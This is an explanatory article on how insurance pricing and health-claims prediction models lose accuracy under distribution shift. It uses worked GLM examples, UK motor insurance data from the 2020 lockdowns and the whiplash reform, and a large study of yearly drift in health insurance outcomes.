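# Insurance models under distribution shift: anticipating and detecting failure after deployment

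## How claims and policyholders change after a model is trained

An insurance pricing model uses what an insurer knows about a customer to predict how many claims the customer will make and how much they will cost. Insurers must quote a price before they know their costs, so they fit these models to policies and claims from earlier years. They use similar models to select applicants for life insurance and to forecast the medical spending of a health plan's members. All these models rest on the assumption that next year's customers and claims will resemble past ones. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data the insurer applies it to.

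Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance prices, expect such differences to build up. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2021), the American professional body for actuaries in property and casualty insurance, tells its members that any model's predictive accuracy generally declines as the world changes. *Dynamic online prediction model and its application to automobile claim frequency data* (2023) makes the same observation about motor insurance, where conditions change slowly over time and can also change because of new legislation. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, defines "model drift" as the decay of a model's performance over time as the data move away from those used in training.

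### What a pricing model predicts

The training data is a table with one row for each policy and period. Each row lists the number of claims, the exposure and the rating factors, which are the characteristics that determine the price, such as the driver's age or the type of car. Exposure is the length of time the policy was in force, so a one-year policy that starts on 1 October adds a quarter of a year to that calendar year's total. The number of claims divided by exposure is the claim frequency. Total losses divided by the number of claims is the severity, or average cost per claim. Werner and Modlin's *Basic Ratemaking*, which is on the syllabus for American actuaries, gives an example with 100,000 claims, 2,000,000 units of exposure and $300 million of losses. The frequency is 5% and the severity is $3,000, so the expected loss is $150 per unit of exposure. The insurer then adds expenses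 and profit.

Realistic claim frequencies in motor insurance range from about 2 claims per 100 years of exposure for excellent drivers to 25 for inexperienced ones, the range that *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) uses in its simulations. Insurers often model frequency and severity separately. Every policy provides data on frequency, including the large majority without a claim, but only policies with claims provide data on severity (*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, 2026).

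The standard tool for both is the generalized linear model, or GLM. For frequency it usually has this form:

predicted frequency = exp(b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …)

The x's are the rating factors written as numbers, and the b's are coefficients that software estimates from past claims. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, each rating factor multiplies the prediction by some amount. Multiplying the predicted frequency by the exposure gives the expected number of claims.

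A severity model works the same way. In an illustration from the Casualty Actuarial Society, the intercept b0 is 5.8, each year of age adds 0.1 and being married subtracts 0.15. For a married driver of 25, the sum is 8.15, which gives an average claim of exp(8.15), or about $3,463. The formula accepts any age, so it gives roughly $597,000 for an unmarried driver of 75, whether or not the data included anyone of that age.

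A model is calibrated when its average predictions match the observed averages. This may be true only for the portfolio as a whole, or also within each group of policies that receive the same prediction. Actuaries call the stricter version auto-calibration. According to *Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025), it matters because each price group then pays for its own claims and no group subsidises another. A standard frequency GLM exactly reproduces the total claims in its training data, but *The Balance Property* (2026) warns that forecasts for later years may need a further correction.

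### From old claims to new prices

The newest claims behind a price are commonly a year old or more when the price takes effect. Claims take time to come in, and staff then have to join the policy and claims databases, fit and check the model, and program the new rates. American insurers may also have to wait for a regulator to approve the rates. The Insurance Research Council found that the average time from request to approval in car insurance had grown from 39 days to 54. The rates then apply to policies sold over the following year or so, and each policy runs for a further term.

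These delays add up to several years. Werner and Modlin use data on 2011 accidents to price annual policies sold throughout 2015. The midpoint of the accidents that the new prices must cover is 4.5 years after the midpoint of the accidents in the data, and the last policy expires five years after the last accident in the data. Even on the quicker annual schedule that Brauer and colleagues describe, the model that sets prices for 2025 uses data from 2020 to 2023.

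Actuaries estimate a yearly trend in losses and use it to adjust past losses before setting prices. At 1% a year, they raise losses from 2011 by about 4.6% when calculating the 2015 price. Because this factor multiplies all the losses alike, it gives every customer the right price only if everyone's risk has risen in the same proportion.

### A different mix, or a different risk

Let X stand for a policyholder's rating factors and Y for the claims. The joint distribution of the two splits into a product:

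P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X) is the mix of policyholders, and P(Y | X) is the distribution of claims among policyholders with the same rating factors. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), whether or not the mix changes. Many machine-learning researchers call these "virtual drift" and "real drift", respectively, and "data drift" can mean either.

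An invented portfolio shows why an insurer needs to tell them apart. It has two groups of drivers, and the frequencies are claims per 100 years of exposure.

| | Young drivers | Older drivers | Whole portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model was trained | 20% of exposure, frequency 10 | 80% of exposure, frequency 5 | 6 |
| After a change of mix | 40% of exposure, frequency 10 | 60% of exposure, frequency 5 | 7 |
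| After a rise in older drivers' risk | 20% of exposure, frequency 10 | 80% of exposure, frequency 6.25 | 7 |

A GLM for the training period needs one rating factor, x1, which is 1 for a young driver and 0 for an older one. The base claim frequency, exp(b0), is 0.05, and the multiplier for young drivers, exp(b1), is 2. If the mix of young and older drivers changes, the model does not need updating. As more young drivers sign up, its predicted total rises from 6 to 7 claims, and total premiums rise with it.

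If older drivers start to have more accidents, the model still predicts 6 claims per 100 years while the portfolio produces 7. The quick remedy is to recalibrate, which means adjusting the level of the existing predictions, here by multiplying every price by 7/6. This corrects the total but overcharges young drivers, who pay for 11.67 claims per 100 years and have 10, and undercharges older drivers, who pay for 5.83 and have 6.25. Refitting, which means estimating the model again on new data, would raise the base frequency to 0.0625 and cut the multiplier for young drivers from 2 to 1.6.

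The wrong prices can then make the total wrong as well. Suppose half of the young drivers leave for a cheaper insurer. The remaining portfolio has 6.67 claims per 100 years and the scaled model predicts 6.48, a shortfall of nearly 3%, although nobody's driving has changed since the correction. Scaling also doesn't change how the model ranks policies from low to high risk. Actuaries measure the quality of that ranking separately with the Gini score, which ignores the level of the predictions.

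An insurer that sees only the portfolio total rise from 6 claims to 7 cannot tell whether the mix of policyholders or the risk within a group has changed. A breakdown by group can distinguish the two, but a change in mix shows up sooner, because the insurer can see it in its own applications on the day it sells the policies. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that detecting a change in risk typically requires known outcomes. It also takes a fair number of them. Over 1,280 years of older drivers' exposure, the insurer would expect 64 claims at the old frequency and 80 at the new one. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 8 in either direction, so the rise of 16 only begins to stand out at this volume.

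Whether a change is covariate shift or concept drift also depends on which rating factors the model has. For example, an insurer that does not record age might predict a risk of 6 for every driver. If the share of young drivers in its portfolio rises from 20% to 40%, the average risk rises from 6 to 7. This would be harmless covariate shift for a model that includes age, but it is concept drift for this insurer's model because it treats all drivers alike.

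### When a change of mix does harm

The IEEE overview *Concept drift* describes a change in P(Y | X) as the case that harms predictive performance. That is true of a model with the right frequency for every group, such as the two-group model above. But Brauer and colleagues point out that a fitted model may be poor in some region of the data, and its performance will fall if more of the new business comes from there.

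Bad luck in a small sample is enough to cause this. The invented insurer might have trained its model when only 100 of its 10,000 years of exposure came from young drivers. At their true frequency of 10 claims per 100 years, it would expect 10 claims from them, but it could easily have recorded 7 by chance. The model would then estimate their frequency at 7. The error hardly matters for that portfolio, since the predicted average is 5.02 and the true average is 5.05. But if the insurer then advertises to students and the young share reaches 20%, the model predicts an average of 5.4 when the true average is 6, and premiums based on it are 10% too low.

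GLMs offer little protection against this because they give full weight to the data in each category, however sparse. The Casualty Actuarial Society illustrates this with a sales territory that has only eight claims. If territory is the only rating factor, the model's prediction there is the plain average of those eight claims. The software reports a large standard error but still uses the estimate. Errors of this kind can also arise from causes other than thin data. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) examines a model built on real claims with just two rating factors, vehicle age and driver age. Its predictions are too low for the youngest drivers and too high for drivers aged 28 to 42. An insurer using that model would get less accurate predictions simply by attracting more of the youngest drivers.

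In the extreme case, the training data contain no customers of a certain kind. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual definition of concept drift then fails. The old data leave P(Y | X) undefined for those customers, so there is nothing to compare the new risk with. Data that differ from the training data in a way that matters for the model are called out-of-distribution. The 75-year-old with the $597,000 claim would be an example if the training data included nobody over 40. How much accuracy a model loses in a given shift therefore depends on the model as well as the shift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of the field, calls the connection between drift and a model's loss "rather vague".

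### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring change

Researchers also distinguish four patterns in how risk changes over time, and a change in the law can produce two of them. Werner and Modlin describe a reform of benefits that takes effect on 15 August 2010 and raises the cost of claims by 5%. If it applies to every accident from that day on, the drift is sudden, because the relation between customers and costs changes on a single date. Half of the losses in that quarter fall under the new rules.

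If the reform applies only to policies sold from that day on, the drift is gradual. Customers under the new rules make up a growing share until the last old policy expires a year later. In the same quarter, only about 3% of the losses fall under the new rules. A monitoring team looking at the autumn figures would see almost no change under this version of the law and a clear jump under the other, though the eventual rise in cost is the same.

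In incremental drift, the risk itself changes slowly instead of alternating between two distinct states. For example, medical costs and repair bills rise, or safer cars gradually reduce the number of accidents. Trend factors are designed to adjust for this kind of change, and they work as long as it is steady and affects all policyholders alike.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes recurring drift by the return of an earlier relation after an interval. For example, winter weather raises the frequency of some claims each year, and spring lowers it again. An insurer that compared January's claims with July's would find a difference every year and might refit a good model, so it should compare them with the previous January's.

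### Late claims and silent errors

Outcome delay is the time between predicting claims and learning whether the prediction was right. For an annual policy, it is at least a year if no accident happens, since the customer may still crash on the last day. After an accident, the insurer has to wait for the report and then for the final bill. Claims for damage to cars and homes settle quickly, but claims for injuries at work and claims against businesses can take many years.

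In an example from Werner and Modlin, reported losses from accidents in 2002 grew from $1.0 million at 15 months after the start of that year to $1.5 million at 27 months and about $2.2 million at 75 months. At 15 months, the insurer had therefore recorded only 46% of the eventual cost. Actuaries estimate the rest by assuming that new claims will develop at the same pace as old ones, a method called the chain ladder.

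That pace can also change. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) calls this pattern drift and gives a change in the settlement process as a common cause. Pattern drift can completely hide a deterioration. If the eventual cost rose by a sixth, as in the two-group portfolio, while slower handling cut the share reported at 15 months from 46% to 39%, the first count would look the same as in a normal year.

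In silent degradation, a deployed model loses accuracy without producing an error message, and nobody notices until someone compares its predictions with outcomes. The pricing formula doesn't account for changes in the world, so it still predicts a frequency of 5 for an older driver after the true figure has risen to 6.25. Methods that track a model's errors have to wait for outcomes, and the IEEE overview ranks this wait as their main practical obstacle. Tests on incoming applications don't have to wait, but they detect only changes in the mix of customers. In the portfolio where older drivers' risk rises, the mix stays at 20% and 80%, so such a test would find nothing.

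Interpretability, which here means examining a model to learn what it will do on inputs it has not yet received, can also provide early information. An actuary who reads the coefficients of the severity formula can find the $597,000 prediction before any 75-year-old applies, but cannot learn from the formula that older drivers have begun to crash more often.

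## UK motor insurance during and after the 2020 lockdowns

In spring 2020 the risk of nearly every driver in Britain changed within weeks. The government told people to stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19, and vehicle use fell to about a third of its normal level. According to the Department for Transport, car traffic in Great Britain was 24.7% lower in 2020 than in 2019, and was still 7.2% below the 2019 level in 2022. For insurers this was sudden concept drift followed by a partial return, and they could not have predicted it from past claims.

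### How far claims fell

The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, counted 19% fewer settled claims in 2020 than in 2019. Total payouts fell by only 6%, to £8.3 billion, as Wallace reported in *ABI reveals impact of COVID on car insurance claims and total payouts*. Many claims settled in a year come from accidents in earlier years, so these figures understate the drop in new claims.

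The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British insurers treat customers, later collected data from 12 insurers with more than half of the private motor market. The FCA's *Motor Insurance Claims Analysis* (2025) reports that the number of newly reported claims fell by 25%. The accounting and consulting firm EY, citing the ABI's quarterly statistics, gave a fall of 28%, probably also for new claims. In the second quarter of 2020 alone, insurers received 324,000 new claims, down from 678,000 in the previous quarter, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Motor Claims Fell Significantly in Quarter 2*.

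The average cost of a claim also depends on which claims are counted. Scottish Financial News reported that the ABI's average payment rose by 17%, from £3,400 to £4,000. The average notified claim in the FCA's data rose by less than 3%. Small claims settle fastest, so when accidents suddenly became rare, the number of small settlements would have fallen first. That would raise the average payment even if no claim cost more.

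Some claims became more expensive, and *The road ahead to motor insurance reserving* (Malakar, 2021) lists speeding, scarce parts and mechanics, and longer periods of car hire as reasons. In the FCA's data, the average cost of an injury claim rose by 14%. The average cost across all claims changed much less because there were 32% fewer injury claims, which are more expensive than other claims.

Insurers had based most of the prices in force during 2020 on years with normal traffic. Some gave rebates, but the average price of new comprehensive cover fell by only 1%, according to the BBC's *Car insurance claims plunge as drivers stay at home*. As a result, the market had its best year on record. Its net combined ratio was 90.3%, meaning that insurers spent about 90p on claims and expenses for every £1 of premiums, compared with £1.01 in 2019.

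### A model trained on 2016–2019

The FCA's figures can be used to estimate roughly how wrong an older model would have been. Suppose an insurer with an average portfolio trained its models on 2016–2019 data and calibrated them to 2019 levels. Its frequency model predicts 12.8 claims per 100 policies a year and its severity model predicts £2,410 per claim, so the expected cost is £309 per policy. The last column of the table compares that £309 with the actual cost per policy, assuming the insurer neither updated the models nor added a trend.

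| Year | Claims per 100 policies | Average claim | Claims cost per policy | Prediction of £309 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.8 | £2,410 | £309 | correct |
| 2020 | 9.5 | £2,476 | £236 | 31% too high |
| 2021 | 10.6 | £2,629 | £278 | 11% too high |
| 2022 | 11.6 | £3,106 | £360 | 14% too low |
| 2023 | 11.9 | £3,293 | £391 | 21% too low |

In 2020 the frequency model's predictions were 35% too high and the severity model's were slightly too low. By 2023 the frequency predictions were only 8% too high, but the severity predictions were 27% too low. At some point between 2021 and 2022 the two errors cancelled, so an insurer that monitored only the cost per policy would have found its prediction exactly right even though both models were wrong.

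The 2020 portfolio looked much like the one before it, so applying the models to it would not have revealed the problem. The number of policies in force rose by 2%. The data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions found that the numbers of people switching insurer and renewing stayed fairly steady from 2019 to September 2021, according to Actuarial Post's *Countering pandemic challenges using data driven solutions*. The models made the same prediction in April 2020 as a year earlier for a 40-year-old with the same car and address, even if the car had not moved for a month.

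Claims notified and car traffic both fell by about a quarter, so the number of claims per mile hardly changed. An insurer that recorded actual mileage, for example with a device in the car, would have seen the change in its data. For that insurer, much of the lockdown was a covariate shift, because its customers became low-mileage drivers, who have few accidents. Customers' own estimates of annual mileage, made before the lockdown, would not have reflected the drop in driving.

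Claims matched traffic in total, but not for every type of claim. The cost of damage to other people's property fell by 27% in 2020, while the cost of stolen vehicles fell by only 15%. An insurer that multiplied every prediction by the same factor would have corrected the total but still charged too little for theft cover.

### A model refitted on 2020

Refitting too quickly leads to the opposite error. A frequency model trained on 2020 alone would predict 9.5 claims per 100 policies, which is 18% too low for 2022 and 20% too low for 2023. Few insurers would rely on a single year, but including 2020 can also bias predictions based on a longer series.

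The American Academy of Actuaries' *Considerations for Handling Auto Insurance Data in the Era of COVID-19* (2021) warned of two ways this could happen. Giving the low-claims period too much weight may make the new rates too low, and including it in a trend calculation may make frequency falsely appear to be declining. On the FCA's numbers, the trend appears to be the greater danger. Suppose frequency was 12.8 claims per 100 policies in each year from 2017 to 2019 and 9.5 in 2020. The plain average of the four years is 12.0, only 3% above the actual frequency in 2022. A straight line fitted to the same years falls by about one claim per 100 policies each year and reaches 8.5 in 2022, which is 27% too low.

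Contaminated data can also distort the price differences between customers. Suppose the insurer began covering electric cars in January 2020 and their drivers have as many accidents as everyone else. All the data on them come from the lockdown year, with a frequency of 9.5, while the other drivers average 12.0 over four years. A GLM that ignores the date would attribute the difference to the cars and give their drivers a 21% discount, which would remain after traffic returned.

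The simplest remedy is to leave out the lockdown period. The Academy accepted this as an option, and *Covid-19 and insurance*, by the consultancy Barnett Waddingham, advised insurers to isolate the data to avoid distorting their pricing models. However, an insurer that did so in 2021 was left with claims from 2019 and earlier, and discarded any evidence of lasting change. Its prediction of 12.8 would have been 10% too high for 2022. The FCA's insurers and the Department for Transport attributed the lasting part of the fall to remote working, safer cars and safer roads.

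A second remedy keeps the data and adds a time effect to the formula:

predicted frequency = exp(b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + cL)

L is 1 for claims data from the lockdown period and 0 for other data. In the example, c is about −0.30, which multiplies every prediction for 2020 by 0.74. This coefficient then accounts for the low claim frequency that year, and the false discount for electric cars disappears. This works if the lockdown reduced everyone's risk by the same proportion. If commuters' risk fell more than pensioners', the model needs a separate time effect for each group.

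To set a price for the following year, the actuary must also choose a value for L, where 0 means a full return to the old frequency and 1 means permanent lockdown. A value of 0.33 would have given the right frequency for 2022, but the actuary could not have learned that from 2020 claims. In *Examining Auto Loss Trends through the COVID Pandemic*, Richardson and Hartman modelled American losses more flexibly, using dynamic linear models, in which the coefficients can change over time.

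The third remedy is to adjust by mileage, for example by counting exposure in miles instead of years. The Academy noted that pricing plans that already include mileage or driving data may need no further correction. The insurer still has to forecast how much people will drive, but it can check that forecast against traffic counts long before the claims are complete. Harrison reports in *Whats going on in the UK motor market* that car mileage appears to have settled at about 92% of its earlier average.

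The Academy did not prescribe any of these methods. It reminded actuaries that they typically look 12 to 24 months ahead when setting car insurance rates, and should leave out changes that will not last into that period. It also suggested examining each type of cover separately, monitoring results often and not overreacting to the data. This advice is sensible, but actuaries must still judge which changes will last.

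### The whiplash reform of May 2021

While traffic was still recovering, a change in the law in England and Wales altered the cost of whiplash claims. Whiplash is a common soft-tissue injury, typically to the neck. Before the reform, claimants and insurers negotiated compensation, or a court decided it. The Ministry of Justice's *Post-implementation review of the Whiplash Reform Programme* (2025) reports that the average award for an injury expected to last nine months was then about £2,600. For accidents from 31 May 2021, a fixed tariff set the payment at £840. The ministry's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries* (2025) shows that the government raised this to £965 for accidents from 31 May 2025.

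A severity model trained on older claims would therefore predict about three times the new payment for such an injury. But insurers could correct this before any claims arrived under the new rules, because the government had announced the reform in November 2015 and published the regulations in February 2021 (Parker and Folan, 2021). An annual policy sold on 1 December 2020 turned out to cover six months under each set of rules. If accidents are spread evenly over the year, the expected award for a nine-month injury on that policy is £1,720, halfway between the old and new amounts. The one difficulty was that the start date kept changing. In January 2021, Malakar still gave it as April.

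Claimants' behaviour was harder to predict. One insurer told the FCA that the share of claims for tariff injuries alone had fallen from 70% to 55%, while other injuries, such as psychological trauma, had increased. The average injury claim in the FCA's data rose by 81% between 2019 and 2023, even though the law had made whiplash claims cheaper. Data from five insurers suggest that the most serious injury claims had become much more expensive. But there were 41% fewer injury claims overall, so the total cost of injuries per policy rose by just 2%, much less than the average claim alone would suggest.

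The reform also overlapped with the recovery in traffic, so comparing injury claims before and after May 2021 does not isolate its effect. HM Treasury's *The Civil Liability Act's effect on motor insurance policyholders* (2025) reports the insurers' own estimates of what would have happened without the Act, the law behind the reform. The insurers estimated that, in the year to March 2023, injury claims cost 7.8% less than they otherwise would have and the average premium was £15 lower.

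### From record profit to record loss

In mid-2021 EY forecast that the market would return to losses, with a combined ratio of 103% that year and 112% the next.

| Year | EY's forecast in 2021 | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103% | 96.6% |
| 2022 | 112% | 109.5% |
| 2023 | | 112.7% |
| 2024 | | 98% |
| 2025 | | 102% (estimate) |

EY's forecast was right about the direction of the change but expected it too early. Commuting stayed low in 2021 and kept claims down, according to EY's *UK motor insurers achieve profit for second year running in 2021* (2022). EY's expectation of losses was understandable at the time. The insurer Admiral also said in March 2021 that claims frequency was likely to return to more normal levels, as Heming reported in *Admiral profit boosted as pandemic reduces car journeys*.

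The return of traffic accounts for the smaller part of the rise in claims costs after the lockdowns. Between 2021 and 2022, the claims cost per policy rose by 29%, according to the FCA. Claim frequency rose by 9% and the average claim by 18%, so about two-thirds of the increase came from more expensive claims. Cars had become more valuable, and parts and mechanics were scarce. From 2019 to 2023, the average value of an insured car rose by 42%, the wait before a repair began grew from 15 days to 31, and the hourly cost of labour rose from £35 to £45.

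This inflation was concept drift in severity, and it would have made even a model never trained on lockdown data less accurate. Average claim costs were similar in 2017, 2018 and 2019, so projecting severity from trends before the pandemic, as Malakar had suggested cautious actuaries might do, would have missed most of the later rise. The lockdowns also made the inflation harder to notice. In 2021 the average claim cost 9% more than in 2019, but the cost per policy was 10% lower because there were fewer claims. Harrison adds that distorted claims data weakened the feedback to pricing from reserving, which estimates what past accidents will eventually cost.

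Competition and regulation also affected the results. Among the insurers in the FCA's sample, the average premium fell from £443 in 2019 to £418 in 2021. According to Harrison, the market cut premiums in response to the good claims experience of 2020. New FCA rules on prices for new and renewing customers then brought renewal prices down in early 2022. EY (2023) attributed the 2022 loss largely to high inflation and low premiums.

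Insurers raised their prices by 25% in 2023, but that year was the worst on record, according to EY's *UK motor insurers to report profitable 2024* (2024). Policies sold cheaply in 2022 were still covering accidents in 2023. In the same December 2024 publication, EY forecast a ratio of 93% for 2024, five points below the later figure of 98%.

EY's *UK motor insurers expected to remain loss-making in 2026* (2026) forecasts a combined ratio of 108% for 2026, mainly because of premium cuts since late 2024 and rising claims costs. EY expects the number of claims to stay broadly stable. An insurer with an accurate model can still make such a loss by knowingly selling below the predicted cost to keep customers.

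These public figures show the market's results, not the errors of individual insurers' models, and results differ widely between companies. Sabre's *Full year results 2022* (2023) reports a combined ratio of 79.4% in 2021 and 96.0% in 2022, so the insurer still made an underwriting profit in 2022, when the market lost money. Measuring its model's errors would require the predicted frequency and severity for each policy, before any commercial adjustment to the price, and the claims that followed.

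## Yearly change in 242 health insurance outcomes

Health insurers have records of most of the diagnoses, tests and treatments their members receive, so they can check hundreds of prediction models for drift at once. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) did this retrospectively for 2015 to 2020. It used claims from Independence Blue Cross, a Philadelphia-area insurer, for more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

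The study covers 242 outcomes: 100 first diagnoses, such as type 2 diabetes, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. For each outcome and year, Ji and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that the outcome will appear in a patient's claims within three months:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

The x's are more than 15,000 features, mainly yes/no indicators of what the patient's record contained in the past 30 days. A positive coefficient b raises the predicted probability and a negative one lowers it. Comparing each year with the one before gave 1,010 tasks. Each laboratory or procedure outcome has five comparisons, and each diagnosis has three because diagnoses require a longer medical history.

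### Testing whether a newer model does better

Ji and colleagues measure a model by its AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher prediction to a random patient who went on to have the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A task has shifted if this difference is above zero:

AUC of this year's model on this year's data − AUC of last year's model on this year's data

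For headaches, the 2019 model had an AUC of 0.616 on patients from 2020, and a model trained on 2020 data had 0.634. Comparing two models avoids estimating P(Y | X) directly, which is infeasible with 15,000 features because few patients have the same record.

Some difference between the two models will arise by chance, so Ji and colleagues use a permutation test. If the models were equally good, it would not matter which one produced which prediction. The test therefore converts the predictions to ranks, swaps the two models' ranks for about half of the patients, chosen at random, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this 2,000 times. If 19 of the shuffles give a larger difference than the real one, the p-value is (1 + 19)/2,001, or about 1%. Each patient contributes 34 monthly samples on average, and these resemble one another, so the test swaps all of a patient's samples together.

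At a 5% significance level, 1,010 tests would produce about 50 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Ji and colleagues limit these with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and sets a stricter cut-off when fewer of them are small. The procedure is meant to keep false alarms to 5% of the tasks flagged. They also ignore differences in AUC of 0.01 or less, which they consider too small to matter clinically.

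### How many outcomes shifted

For the population as a whole, 98 of the 1,010 tasks had shifted, or 9.7%. Most of these were in a single year.

| Year | Tasks | Shifted tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 142 | 10 | 7.0% |
| 2017 | 142 | 6 | 4.2% |
| 2018 | 242 | 12 | 5.0% |
| 2019 | 242 | 8 | 3.3% |
| 2020 | 242 | 62 | 25.6% |

Before the pandemic, a one-year-old model usually ranked patients about as well as a new one. Of the 36 tasks that shifted in those years, 32 involved laboratory results. Upper respiratory tract infection was the only diagnosis that shifted before 2020.

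These results do not establish that 95% of an insurer's models are safe to keep for another year. AUC, like the Gini score, does not depend on the level of the predictions, so this test would miss even a uniform fall in risk as large as the 2020 fall in motor claims. The study also compares only adjacent years, so it does not estimate how much performance a model loses over three or four years of use.

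### What the affected sub-populations prove

Ji and colleagues also searched each task for a sub-population in which the old model did worse, and found one in 93.0% of tasks. A small overall drop in accuracy can conceal a much larger drop in a sub-population. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a hospital readmission model with an accuracy of 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. If a tenth of the patients account for the entire two-point loss, the model's accuracy for them is 20 points lower.

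But the 93.0% is much weaker evidence of drift than the 9.7%. The search labels each patient by whether this year's model came closer to the actual outcome than last year's. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes/no splits, to reproduce the labels, and the tree can use the outcome itself as well as the patient's features. Ji and colleagues justify using the outcome with the example of cancer screening starting at 45 instead of 50. The old model will miss cancers in people aged 45 to 50, so the group to examine is people of that age with a cancer diagnosis.

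However, a search that uses the outcome can find such a group even when nothing has changed. Suppose an analyst trains models A and B on two random samples from the same year. By chance, B's predictions will be slightly higher than A's for some patients and slightly lower for others. The analyst then selects the patients who fell ill and had a higher prediction from B than from A, and those who stayed well and had a lower one. B will always rank the patients in this group at least as well as A does, and A will rank the remaining patients at least as well as B does. Ji and colleagues tested their groups on patients they had held back, but that does not solve the problem, because the same rule selects the same kinds of patients there.

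They did check one outcome, training in self-care, for this kind of noise. Predictions from the 2015 and 2016 models differed more than those from two 2016 models, which suggests that some of the change was real. But the two 2016 models shared two-thirds of their training patients, so their predictions would have been similar anyway. The check also doesn't estimate how often the whole search would succeed on two models from the same year.

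Such groups are also hard to use because an insurer cannot tell whether a patient belongs to one until the outcome is known, which is after it makes the prediction. Singh and colleagues define their subgroups by inputs alone. They also require the user to choose a minimum group size and a minimum loss of performance in advance, so that trivial differences don't set off an alarm.

### A new formula for kidney function

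Some of the shifts before 2020 came from changes in record-keeping. Doctors judge kidney function by a number called eGFR, which laboratories calculate from a blood test. A value below 60 corresponds to stage 3 kidney disease. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in the data switched from one eGFR formula, MDRD, to another, CKD-EPI. The database stores the results of each formula under separate codes.

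Four of the six eGFR outcomes shifted in 2018. The 2017 model for low MDRD results could correctly predict that a patient would have poor kidney function in 2018 and still be counted as wrong, because the laboratory had filed the result under CKD-EPI. The 2017 model for low CKD-EPI results had learned from the few laboratories that switched early, so it missed many low results.

Ji and colleagues call this label shift, a change in the overall frequency of an outcome. It is also concept drift, because the same patient now had a different chance of receiving a given code even with unchanged kidneys. The remedy was to merge the six outcomes into one. The combined outcome's frequency stayed between 2.5% and 3.1%, and the 2017 and 2018 models for it both reached an AUC of about 0.91 on 2018 data. Someone who knew about the new formula could have merged the outcomes before any 2018 results arrived.

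### Fewer visits in 2020

The pandemic changed the inputs of nearly all the models at once. To find out which inputs had changed, Ji and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish patient records from 2019 and 2020, using April to December of each year. They then tested the features the classifier relied on and found that 781 had changed in frequency. Visits to doctors' offices and emergency departments fell, while telemedicine grew.

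Claims for diabetes also fell, but prescriptions for metformin, a common diabetes drug, rose. High blood pressure and high cholesterol followed the same pattern. Probably as many people were ill as before, but fewer had a recent visit on record. The absence of a diabetes claim in the past 30 days was therefore weaker evidence that a patient did not have diabetes. This made the change more than covariate shift, because both the mix of records and the meaning of a given record changed. Ji and colleagues call it domain shift.

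An insurer could have detected the change in the inputs without waiting for outcomes, but correcting for it was harder. Ji and colleagues tried several remedies on the headache model, because the frequency of headaches had stayed at about 0.51%. They extended the patient history from 30 days to a year, kept only demographics, calendar month and prescriptions, or filled in entries that were probably missing. The table shows the AUC on 2020 data.

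| Inputs | 2019 model | 2020 model |
|---|---|---|
| Past 30 days | 0.616 | 0.634 |
| Past 365 days | 0.678 | 0.692 |
| Demographics, month and prescriptions | 0.581 | 0.606 |
| Past 30 days, missing entries filled in | 0.649 | 0.668 |

A gap remained in every case, so Ji and colleagues conclude that none of these methods solved the problem. They also tried the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to old records that resemble new ones, but it lowered the 2019 model's AUC to 0.611.

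In the table, the 2019 model with a year of records did better in 2020 than the new model with 30 days of records, so it would be the better choice for an insurer deciding between them. The 2019 model still counts as shifted because the definition compares it only with a newer model of the same design.

### The end of payment for inpatient consultations

The frequency of inpatient consultations, in which a specialist advises on a patient in hospital, fell from 0.52% in 2018 to 0.35% in 2019. It fell from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with congestive heart failure, and from 3.5% to 1.2% among those with atherosclerosis, or narrowed coronary arteries. The share of patients with each condition hardly changed, so monitoring those inputs would not have revealed these declines.

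Ji and colleagues found the change by comparing the coefficients of the two years' models. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient and looked for features whose interval was entirely above zero in one year and entirely below zero in the other. Heart failure and atherosclerosis both met this test. The test is strict because it excludes any coefficient that keeps its sign, even one that shrinks from 2 to 0.5.

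After the reversal, heart-failure patients still received consultations at about five times the average frequency (1.8%). A coefficient measures the difference between patients whose records are otherwise similar, and here heart failure was a sign of membership of a Medicare plan, which the model did not include. Medicare is the American public insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. About 1.8% of Medicare members in the data had heart failure, compared with less than 0.1% of other members. Consultations fell from 1.3% to 0.4% among Medicare members and stayed at 0.4% among the rest.

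Ji and colleagues attribute this to Medicare, which they say stopped paying for inpatient consultations in March 2018. But traditional Medicare stopped recognising consultation codes in January 2010, according to HHS, the US health department. The insurer, Independence, announced on 3 May 2018 that its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, would stop paying for the codes on 1 August (*Changes to reimbursement of consultation codes*, 2018).

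The notice also told doctors to bill such visits under other codes. Specialists may therefore have seen as many patients as before, and at least part of the fall from 7.5% to 1.8% was a change in recording, as with the kidney formula. The insurer knew about this change three months in advance, whereas comparing coefficients required outcomes from 2019.

Independence (2020) extended the rule to its commercial members from 15 April 2020, again with three months' notice. The test did not flag inpatient consultations that year, possibly because the new rule made them less frequent for most of the remaining patients without changing the order of those patients much.

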